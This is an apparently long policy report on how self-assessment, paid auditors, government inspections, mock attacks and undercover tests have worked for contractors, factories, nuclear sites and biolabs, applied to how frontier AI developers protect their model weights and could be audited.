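A contractor's self-assessed score can be far from the truth. In January 2021 the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the correct score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company had implemented only 22% of the requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. It left the old score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

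The consultant's audit was apparently accurate, but the consultant worked for MORSECORP and had no duty to tell the government. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower as the company's head of security. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

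The False Claims Act gives self-attestation some force, even where nobody has stolen anything. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included missing controls and inaccurate assessments, though the government did not allege a specific cyberattack or data breach (Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026)). But the alleged failings went back to January 2018. Detection depends largely on an insider who knows the truth and is willing to sue their employer. A company that makes an honest mistake is generally not liable. The Act also would not apply to an AI developer's public statement about how it guards its weights unless a federal contract contained the promise, because the statement alone is not a claim for government money.

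### When the audited company chooses the auditor

An outside audit should be more reliable than a self-assessment, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to look too closely. A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, measured the effect of this incentive. Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

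In the treated half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to a random sample of these plants and measured the same pollutants at the same places, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the researchers took independent measurements there too.

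Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a convenient number. Under the new arrangement, they were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people.

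The plants responded by modestly reducing their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came from the plants that had been furthest over the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from a truthful report, because the regulator tended to save its severe penalties for them. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who rechecked the work at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. If auditors had been assigned at random but not rechecked, they might have been independent but lazy. Security is also harder to recheck than smoke emissions. A second engineer can confirm whether a server requires two login steps, but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether an insider-threat programme is effective.

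Payment cards provide evidence closer to computer security. Online shops that take cards may have to pay an approved company of their choice to scan their websites for weaknesses. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in the Payment Card Industry*, built a shop website with 35 known flaws and had six scanning services examine it. They found that none of the six fully followed the industry's scanning rules and that scanners would certify sites with serious flaws. They then ran a light check on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have ruled out compliance.

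The card study doesn't prove that the fees caused the failures, since some of the scanners may have been badly made. But a shop that wants a certificate gains nothing by paying for a stricter scan. The industry body tests scanning companies before it approves them, and this did not prevent the problem. Similarly, under CMMC, government assessors must examine a firm's own computer systems before the firm can assess contractors. That shows the firm can protect its own data, but not that it will give a paying client a failing result.

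### Inspectors, and what happens after they leave

A government inspector doesn't depend on the inspected company for income. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected sites look worse than others, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections change anything. But California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous industries with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

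Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business. They used insurance claims, which are a better measure than violations because they record whether people were hurt, and because inspectors couldn't have lowered the number of claims by being lenient.

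The Gujarat regulator had less success when it inspected plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and her colleagues, reports a second trial, of 960 plants. For a random half, the number of inspections was raised to the minimum that the regulator's rules prescribed. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. Yet compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

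One reason was that the extra visits rarely led to anything expensive, and the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on the plants it inspected more often. In the owner's calculation, the trial raised q, the chance of detection, but the plants mostly faced a very small penalty F, so q·F barely changed. A Californian employer faced fines and orders to remove hazards, and also saved money when fewer workers were hurt. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the country and the hazard, but the difference in consequences is the most likely explanation for their different results.

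The other reason was that the regulator's inspectors already knew roughly where to go. When they chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, which were the plants the regulator was prepared to punish. The additional visits went to randomly chosen plants and turned up no more of these extreme polluters. The researchers estimated that the average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, counting penalties and the equipment bought afterwards.

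Security inspectors would start with less local knowledge than Gujarat's pollution inspectors had. Neighbours can see smoke from a factory and complain about it, but they can't see that a server is badly guarded. Until an inspectorate had visited every frontier developer at least once, it would have little basis for deciding which of them deserved extra attention. Random or universal visits therefore make more sense for AI weights than they did for Gujarat's factories, provided that serious findings lead to heavy penalties.

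An inspectorate also needs enough staff, which the US regulator of health records has lacked. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must protect patients' records under a law known as HIPAA, and since 2009 the health department has had a legal duty to audit them periodically. In 2016 and 2017, its Office for Civil Rights audited 207 of the hundreds of thousands of organisations the law covers, mostly by reviewing documents. Even these limited audits found that only 14% of the healthcare providers and insurers audited had largely met the duty to analyse the risks to their electronic records.

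The health department's inspector general examined the programme in 2024 and found that the audits had covered only eight of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned the administrative side of security, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards such as locked server rooms and access controls. The office running the audits blamed a shortage of money and staff. It had not run another round since 2017, though it later began one covering 50 organisations. With so few audits, even large fines would have been a weak deterrent. The office treated the audits mainly as a way to help organisations improve.

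Even a well-staffed inspectorate sees a site only on the day it visits. Some inspected laboratories have later turned out to have serious problems that inspectors missed or failed to get corrected.

### Attacking the site on purpose

Guards who know their instructions and have working radios may still fail to stop an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore tests nuclear power plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises. A team trained to imitate the design basis threat tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to cause a release of radiation. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors on their clothing record the hits. Commission inspectors watch and decide whether the plant's security plan worked. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires an exercise at each plant at least every three years.

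These exercises have uncovered weaknesses that paper reviews missed. During the 1990s, the mock attackers exposed significant problems at close to half of the plants they tested, even though each plant had an approved security plan and knew the test date in advance. GAO still thought the tests were too easy. It reported in 2003 that plants faced them only about once every eight years, that some plants used more guards than usual during the tests, and that participants had carried rubber guns. The Commission made the exercises more frequent and more realistic, and defenders have since lost far less often. Better security probably explains part of this improvement, but plants may also have become more practiced at passing a familiar test.

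Choosing the attackers raised the same problem as choosing the auditors. When the Commission brought in a standing team of mock attackers in 2004, the industry's trade association managed it and hired Wackenhut, which also supplied the guards at many of the plants. The attackers could therefore be testing their own colleagues. The Commission set standards for the team and judged the outcome itself, which limited the scope for favouritism, but GAO warned about the appearance of a conflict of interest.

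Exercises have limits whichever team is chosen. The plant must know the date in advance, because real guards with live ammunition have to protect it while their colleagues take part. Nobody fires a real shot or detonates a real bomb, so referees have to judge what a wall would have withstood. A mock attack also does little to test whether the plant would notice an employee who copies documents for years.

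GAO's own undercover tests required no advance notice. In 2007 it reported that its investigators had invented a company and applied by post for a licence to own radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the licence in 28 days without visiting the company, which had no premises. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them dozens of industrial gauges, which together held enough radioactive material to be dangerous in a dirty bomb.

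The Commission responded by requiring officials to meet unknown applicants and visit their sites. GAO tried again with three invented companies and reported the results in 2016. Officials turned two of them down after visiting, which suggests that the visits helped. For the third, GAO rented an empty site, persuaded an official that the company meant to do business there and obtained a licence. GAO then used the genuine licence with one supplier and an altered copy with another. Between them, the suppliers agreed to provide enough material to reach a higher danger category, which has stricter controls.

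In a third test, reported in 2022, GAO investigators used a false name and forged a licence instead of applying for one. Two suppliers accepted it and shipped the goods, which GAO refused on delivery. Suppliers had to verify a buyer's licence with the regulator only for the most dangerous quantities, and GAO had ordered smaller ones. An audit of either supplier might have found nothing wrong, because the rules did not require the check that would have exposed the forgery.

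Three successful deceptions in fifteen years do not show how often real criminals succeed, and a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was sound. But a successful test is harder for a regulator to dispute than an auditor's opinion that its licensing is weak, because the regulator can hardly deny that a shipment reached a company that did not exist.

### Auditing frontier AI developers

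No equivalent of these schemes yet covers all of a frontier developer's security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes one, in which outside experts with access to confidential information would check developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, and would examine risks including model theft. This scope matters for weights because a developer could have an excellent public product and still leave a copy of an unreleased model on a poorly protected server.

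The proposal uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. These are separate from RAND's security levels, which describe the strength of the defence, so a thorough audit could show that a company had reached only SL2.

AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as the near-term goal for developers closest to the state of the art, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. At AAL-3 the auditor relies even less on unverified assumptions, and at AAL-4 the checking is continuous and strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor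 AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Auditors need more access at higher assurance levels. This may include access to the model's internals, records of training and compute use, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. For weight security, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is like going from reading a policy on who may copy the weights to checking the logs to see who did. An auditor doing the second kind of check would probably have quickly found that MORSECORP's score of 104 was wrong.

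Most outside assessments of frontier AI today rely on publicly available information and products. Developers that allow deeper access usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment, and they can influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. They have even more control than the Gujarat factories had before the trial, because those factories had to submit an audit every year. Some AI laws now require audits, but developers still largely decide whether to choose a high level of assurance.

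Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. They would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company. Gujarat's central fund is an obvious candidate. A regulator could charge each developer a levy, assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat a sample of the checks. This would be easier to run for a handful of frontier developers than for hundreds of factories.

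Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they would gain business if developers adopted it. The proposal's timetable depends on finding enough qualified assessors, which the Pentagon had not managed for CMMC, a scheme covering much more ordinary computer security. There are far fewer frontier developers than defence contractors, but the expertise needed to assess them is rarer and their systems change faster. CMMC certificates last three years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

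Live testing would complement such audits. A developer could hire a team to try to steal a dummy file the size of its weights, without telling the staff who guard them. If the team succeeded, that would show the company had not reached the security level it claimed. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that it had, especially at the top of RAND's scale. Ten people working for six weeks amount to little more than one person-year of effort, while the SL5 draft assumes an attack by 1,000 experts working for years with state backing.

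A thorough audit also creates a security risk. The auditor compiles information on how a developer stores its weights, which staff can access them and where the monitoring is weak, which is much of what a thief would need. A foreign intelligence service might find the audit firm an easier target than the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality terms. Those auditors would need the same vetting as the developer's own engineers, and their notes would need the same protection as the systems they describe.

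## How inspected facilities have still failed, and what binding rules cost

Between 2006 and 2015, several laboratories and a nuclear weapons plant had serious failures despite binding rules and regular official oversight. People who doubt that stricter rules make dangerous sites safer often cite these cases. The causes matter because heavier penalties may help where staff ignored a rule, but will not help where staff followed a rule that was technically wrong.

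### Infections that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped colleagues spray Brucella, a select agent, into an aerosol chamber, and became infected while cleaning the chamber. Brucella causes a flu-like illness that can become severe. She was an experienced microbiologist but had no specific training in Brucella and no authorisation to work with it. Federal inspectors made a routine visit to the campus 13 days later and noticed nothing, as GAO reported in 2009. They had little chance of noticing anything, because she did not yet have symptoms and the university had not told the regulator about the aerosol work.

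Doctors identified the infection that April, and the law required the university to report it immediately. The university notified the CDC a year later, and only after the Sunshine Project, a small Texas group that monitored biodefence research, came across the infection in documents it had obtained under the state's freedom of information law.

The CDC stopped the Brucella work in April 2007 and all of Texas A&M's select agent research at the end of June. It had never issued such a broad order before, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reported that a team of 18 investigators then found three vials missing and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents. Earlier inspections had already found problems, but the university kept poor records of what it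 had fixed. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a list of penalties from the health department's inspector general, includes an allegation that the university's responsible official failed to ensure that it corrected problems found in annual inspections.

In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* notes that most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, and that the university had proposed $10,000. The suspension may have hurt more than the fine, since it halted select agent research for more than seven months at a university with an $18 million federal grant for work on bioterrorism agents.

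### A regulator that was also a customer

On 3 August 2007 British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease at a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The virus rarely affects people but spreads quickly among livestock, and an outbreak in 2001 had cost the government more than £3 billion. The strain suggested that the virus had come from Pirbright, a nearby site that the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health shared with Merial, a vaccine manufacturer.

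Live virus probably escaped through the drains, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). It most likely leaked from an effluent pipe, broken open by tree roots, that ran between Merial's buildings and the final treatment plant. Vehicles then probably carried contaminated mud off the site. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) explains that Merial had met its duty to treat its waste before sending it down the pipe. But that first treatment did not reliably kill all the virus, and the pipe leaked before the waste reached the final treatment plant.

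The environment department, Defra, licensed both organisations and usually inspected them every year. Iain Anderson's official inquiry, *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*, found that these inspections were not technical and did not test any part of the facilities. The official in charge knew that live virus was probably entering the drains, but he trusted the final treatment to destroy it. Defra never formally assessed the danger and accepted it as a "tacit risk". The maximum fine for breaching a licence was £5,000. The outbreak infected only eight premises but cost the government about £47 million.

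Defra was also a major customer of the institute, providing 43% of its income at Pirbright. According to the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, Defra devoted less than half of one vet's time to all the laboratories in the highest-risk category, and the local officials responsible for enforcement had never used their powers. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the system for the government, concluded that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked, because Merial had written letters about their condition. Defra replied that the site's managers were responsible for biosecurity and that the regulatory system had not caused the escape.

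Defra's conflict of interest may have mattered less than its lack of staff and engineering knowledge. A fully independent regulator with half of one official's time and no technical tests could easily have missed the pipe too. Still, a department that depends on a laboratory's work has a reason not to look for problems that would close the laboratory. A government that bought services from an AI developer while inspecting its security would have a similar conflict of interest.

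Pirbright's drains were relined, but in November 2007, less than two weeks after Merial resumed vaccine production, a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again. This time the leak was contained, and Merial's licence was suspended the next day. The Health and Safety Executive took over inspection and enforcement in April 2008, and inspectors gained the power to order improvements.

### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

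In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment laboratory at the CDC prepared anthrax samples for colleagues in less protected rooms. They tried to kill the bacteria with a chemical treatment that nobody had properly tested on anthrax spores. They checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none and sent the samples out. About a week later, a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a test plate still in the incubator. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. The CDC's own inquiry found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and could have used a harmless strain.

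A CDC laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006. Safety+Health reported that after the 2014 exposures and an accidental shipment of dangerous bird flu, the agency stopped sending out high-hazard biological material while it reviewed its procedures. The case also raised the problem of independence, because the CDC helps run the select agent programme and holds select agents itself. For that reason, Agriculture Department inspectors lead the visits to CDC laboratories, but GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was still not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees.

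A much larger failure emerged in May 2015. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending other laboratories anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation. A Maryland company grew live bacteria from one of the samples. Investigators found that live spores might have reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and several other countries over more than a decade, though again nobody fell ill. They tested the batches Dugway still held and found live spores in about half.

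Dugway's staff had irradiated the spores and tested them afterwards, but the dose did not always suit the number of spores, and the test samples were too small. Suppose a vial holds ten surviving spores, evenly mixed, and a technician tests 5% of the contents. The chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the technician could follow the instructions perfectly and still certify most such vials as safe.

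Federal regulators had reportedly referred Dugway for possible penalties in 2007 over an earlier failure to kill anthrax. But the select agent rules did not apply to dead material, and no federal standard specified how a laboratory should prove that material was dead. An inspector could therefore find the locks and staff records in order without discovering that the laboratory's method for killing anthrax didn't work. In 2017 the government closed this gap with a rule that requires laboratories to validate their killing methods, test the results and keep certificates.

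GAO had found a different gap at the CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta, where a lightning strike in June 2007 cut power for about an hour and shut down the system that keeps air flowing inwards. Construction workers had earlier cut a grounding cable without the building's managers noticing, and standard building codes did not require anyone to monitor the cable. The laboratory held no live agents yet, so the select agent rules did not apply. BMBL covers hazards that ordinary building codes leave out, but it is only advisory.

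### Intruders at a uranium store

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of the US government's weapons-grade uranium. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the wall of the main uranium store. They painted slogans, splashed human blood on the building and hammered on it until a guard arrived. They did not get inside. A better-equipped group could have used that time to attack the building.

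Y-12 had sensors, cameras and a large armed guard force, as the Energy Department's rules required. The alarms worked on the night of the break-in, but guards had become used to false ones, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been out of order for months. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers. The department's inspector general found that federal officials at the site had known about the backlog of repairs. They had not intervened because they thought their job was to monitor the contractor's management system, not to tell the contractor what to do.

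A few weeks later, inspectors found a copy of a security test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol vehicle before the guards were due to take it. The site's main contractor dismissed the guard company. That company was a successor to the Wackenhut business that had once supplied both guards and mock attackers to nuclear power plants. Y-12 had strict rules, but its overseers had come to rely on the contractor's assurances, much as Gujarat's regulator had relied on auditors the factories paid.

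### What incident counts can show

In 2024, the latest year with published figures, the Federal Select Agent Program received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of theft. One site found its missing material after reporting it, and the other eight losses appeared to be record-keeping errors. The programme counts any exposure at work as a release, including a needle injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the releases made anyone ill.

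Unregistered laboratories, such as those that diagnose patients, reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. A reporting duty limited to registered sites would therefore miss most of the known exposures. Unregistered laboratories often handle a sample on an open bench before they know that it contains a select agent. The figures do not prove that registration makes a laboratory safer, because nobody knows how many samples the unregistered laboratories handled.

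The programme also reports that no laboratory worker has died from select agent work at a regulated site since 2003. That record excludes a University of Chicago scientist who died in 2009 after infection with a weakened plague strain, because the rules exempted the strain. In 2024 the programme carried out 196 inspections, suspended no registrations and referred one organisation for a possible fine. So few penalties could mean that most sites comply or that the programme is lenient.

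Canada has required licensed laboratories to report exposures to a wider range of pathogens since December 2015. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, give the following results:

| Year | Active licences | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences | Confirmed infections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
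| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51.5 | 1 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 46.4 | 2 |
| 2018 | 985 | 94 | 95.4 | 2 |
| 2019 | 996 | 67 | 67.3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 999 | 40 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 45 | 43.8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 40 | 38.2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 65 | 61.5 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 | 1 |

The rate of reported incidents rose by more than three-quarters between 2022 and 2024, but laboratories did not necessarily become more dangerous. They returned to normal work after the pandemic, and the government ran courses, webinars and inspections that taught staff what to report. The 2024 rate was also not significantly different from the average for 2016 to 2023.

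Safety can improve while the official figures get worse. Suppose laboratories have 200 accidents a year and report 20% of them, so the government counts 40. Better training then cuts accidents to 150, and a better reporting system raises the share reported to 50%. The true number has fallen by a quarter, but the government now counts 75, almost twice as many as before, and a minister who judged the reform by that count would probably cancel it.

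Other measures can help show whether a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting or worse safety. In Canada the median delay between an incident and its report fell from 16 days in 2016 to five in 2024, which suggests that laboratories have become more willing or more able to report. Confirmed infections are harder to overlook than minor spills, but they are too few to reveal a trend.

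Private companies in Canada may also be underreporting incidents. They held about half of all laboratory licences in 2024 but reported only six of the 71 exposure incidents. Those six affected an average of four people each, more than in any other sector. Companies may do safer work, or they may report an incident only when too many people know about it to ignore. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that underreporting is possible and that nobody can estimate its scale.

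### What the rules cost research

The best evidence on how the select agent rules affected science comes from a 2010 study by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using a common hospital bacterium not covered by the rules as a control. The number of papers and researchers grew after the rules took effect, though many scientists had feared a decline. But each million dollars of US funding produced far fewer papers, which implied that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. Researchers also left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen with the control bacterium.

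The rules probably explain only part of the cost increase. Federal funding for biodefence rose sharply after the 2001 anthrax letters, and much of it paid for new buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers per dollar. The same funding attracted researchers who might otherwise have avoided the extra paperwork. Research might shrink in a country that introduced similar rules without the money.

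Some laboratories gave up their collections. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax strains in October 2001, before possession required registration, because it did not want the cost and risk of guarding them. Microbiologists later reported that other laboratories had destroyed samples to avoid the select agent rules. Old strains can help scientists trace an outbreak or study how a disease has changed, and some of those lost cannot be replaced. But keeping a collection that nobody uses is a needless security risk. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew from the select agent programme, and all three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the material.

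Binding rules also cause delays. The programme considered 15 applications for registration in 2024, of which 12 had arrived in earlier years, including one from 2019 that it approved. Registered sites also need permission for certain changes to their work, staff or rooms. The programme reviewed and approved 960 such amendments in 2024, about four for every registered site.

GAO could not quantify the research lost to stricter oversight, but considered the effect "very real". Scientists told it that intrusive checks on staff could damage morale by suggesting that nobody could be trusted. A federal advisory board on biosecurity concluded that the extra burden of formal reliability programmes was not justified, because there was too little evidence that they stop insider threats. The government nevertheless introduced suitability checks in 2012 for staff with access to the most dangerous agents.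 Expensive rules can also be applied to material that does not need them. British microbiologists told the House of Commons committee that authorities now classed some microbes as dangerous even though undergraduates had once handled them in practical classes.

By comparison, the regulator itself is cheap. The CDC's part of the select agent programme, including its work on import permits, cost $12.1 million in 2008, or about $50,000 for each organisation it oversaw. Between 2004 and 2008 the number of registered BSL-3 laboratories rose from 415 to 1,362, while the number of CDC inspectors rose only from 25 to 28. Each inspector therefore had about 49 laboratories to cover, up from 17. Cutting the regulator's budget saves the government little money and the laboratories none, because they still have to keep the same records even when there are too few inspectors to read them.

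### Whether stricter rules would have helped

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that more regulation is not necessarily the answer, especially if nobody will enforce it or it fails to address the real problem. It favours matching precautions to the risk of each activity, training more biosafety specialists and improving accident reporting. The virologist Peter Palese told The Scientist that stricter regulation would neither prevent accidents nor stop a determined "mad scientist".

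Several of the failures support part of this argument. More rules would not have helped at Texas A&M, which had already broken the existing ones, or at Y-12, where officials knew equipment was broken and left it unrepaired. More guards and background checks at Dugway would not have stopped the laboratory from sending live anthrax to its customers. But voluntary guidance would not have fixed these problems either. Dugway needed a reliable method for killing spores and a way to make every laboratory use it, which the 2017 rule tried to provide. Pirbright needed someone to test the drains and order repairs.

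Supporters of regulation reply that the public knows about such failures only because reporting is compulsory. This is least convincing for Texas A&M, which ignored its legal duty to report until outsiders obtained its documents. At Pirbright, the first warning came from a farmer with sick cattle. Farmers must report suspected foot-and-mouth disease, so compulsory reporting did help, but the report came from the farmer and not the laboratory. The intruders at Y-12 wanted publicity and waited for the guards, so the public would probably have learned of the break-in without a reporting rule.

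The reply works better for the anthrax cases. CDC staff discovered the 2014 exposures by luck, but the agency then had to report them. The Maryland company that found live spores from Dugway was also legally required to tell the authorities. But compulsory reporting had not helped in the previous ten years, because the laboratories believed the spores were dead. GAO found in 2016 that the select agent programme had identified only ten incidents of incomplete killing since 2003 and missed at least 11 others.

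Binding rules made more difference after each failure was discovered than before. The CDC could close Texas A&M's select agent laboratories until it was satisfied with the repairs, and British officials could suspend Merial's licence within a day, whereas an adviser could only have asked Texas A&M and Merial to stop. These failures also do not show that unregulated sites are safer, since similar accidents there might never become known.

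But harsh penalties can discourage reporting. GAO found that laboratories may hide accidents because they fear bad publicity, punishment or the loss of grants. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), published at Texas A&M, proposes a regulator separate from any agency that funds or conducts research. The regulator would treat most violations as chances to learn, and would immediately penalize only recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. The paper also points out that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified rules and still produce excellent research.

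Under such a system, a laboratory should be penalized much more for hiding an accident than for having one, and inspectors would need a way to find hidden accidents, such as checking staff medical records. When the CDC returned to Texas A&M in 2007 to investigate the Brucella case, its inspectors found blood tests suggesting that several other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those exposures either.

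## How well AI developers have protected weights under their own promises

Frontier developers began promising to protect their model weights in 2023, when no law specifically required this. Laws now require some of them to publish such promises, but the companies still largely decide what to promise and which attackers to plan for. Their record is therefore the most direct test so far of whether voluntary measures can secure weights. This record is harder to judge than that of Responsible Care, because developers publish no measure of security comparable to the chemical plants' emissions reports.

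Model weights had already leaked once by then. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. The model was weak by today's standards, so the harm was limited.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In one of the commitments, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity for proprietary and unreleased model weights, run programmes to detect insider threats, and give access only to staff who needed it. They did not say which attackers they would keep out, and the government set up no way to monitor what they did.

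Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concerned weights, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. A company earned a point only if it had published enough to show it was keeping that part of the promise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

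The companies' average overall score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for weight security was only 17%, the lowest for any commitment, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to deal with insiders.

The 17% figure understates how well the leading developers did. The companies earned eight of 48 possible points, and all eight went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members averaged 44%. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly build products on other companies' models and have few valuable weights to steal, which is why Wang and colleagues want future commitments tailored to each kind of company. This does not explain the zero for Meta, a Forum member that trains large models.

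A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, because the study measured only disclosure. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and a detailed account would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed as much. Confirming that an insider-threat programme exists gives away very little, since any competent spy would assume there is one. With no inspector to ask, outsiders had to rely on what companies disclosed, and the study found that they mostly could not tell whether companies were keeping their promise.

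### What the companies promise now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more detailed promise. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered weight security. They included those of Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which had all scored zero in the study of the White House commitments, so disclosure had improved.

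The table compares the security promises of six large developers. Anthropic's entry is based on its July 2026 policy, and the others are based on the versions in METR's comparison.

| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers the company says it plans for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders |
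| OpenAI | "High" capability, such as meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological threat | No particular class of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Those at RAND's SL2 for most kinds of misuse, rising to SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta | A "high" or "critical" risk of enabling a catastrophe | No particular class of attacker |
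| Microsoft | "High" or "critical" risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at the "high" level |
| xAI | None specific to weights | A motivated attacker not backed by a state |

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to check, because RAND has published what each security level involves. But the company presents those levels as recommendations for the whole field, and says they will protect society only if other developers adopt them too. Meta's promise is among the hardest to check, because it covers protecting a model at the critical threshold from theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, and Meta decides how far that is.

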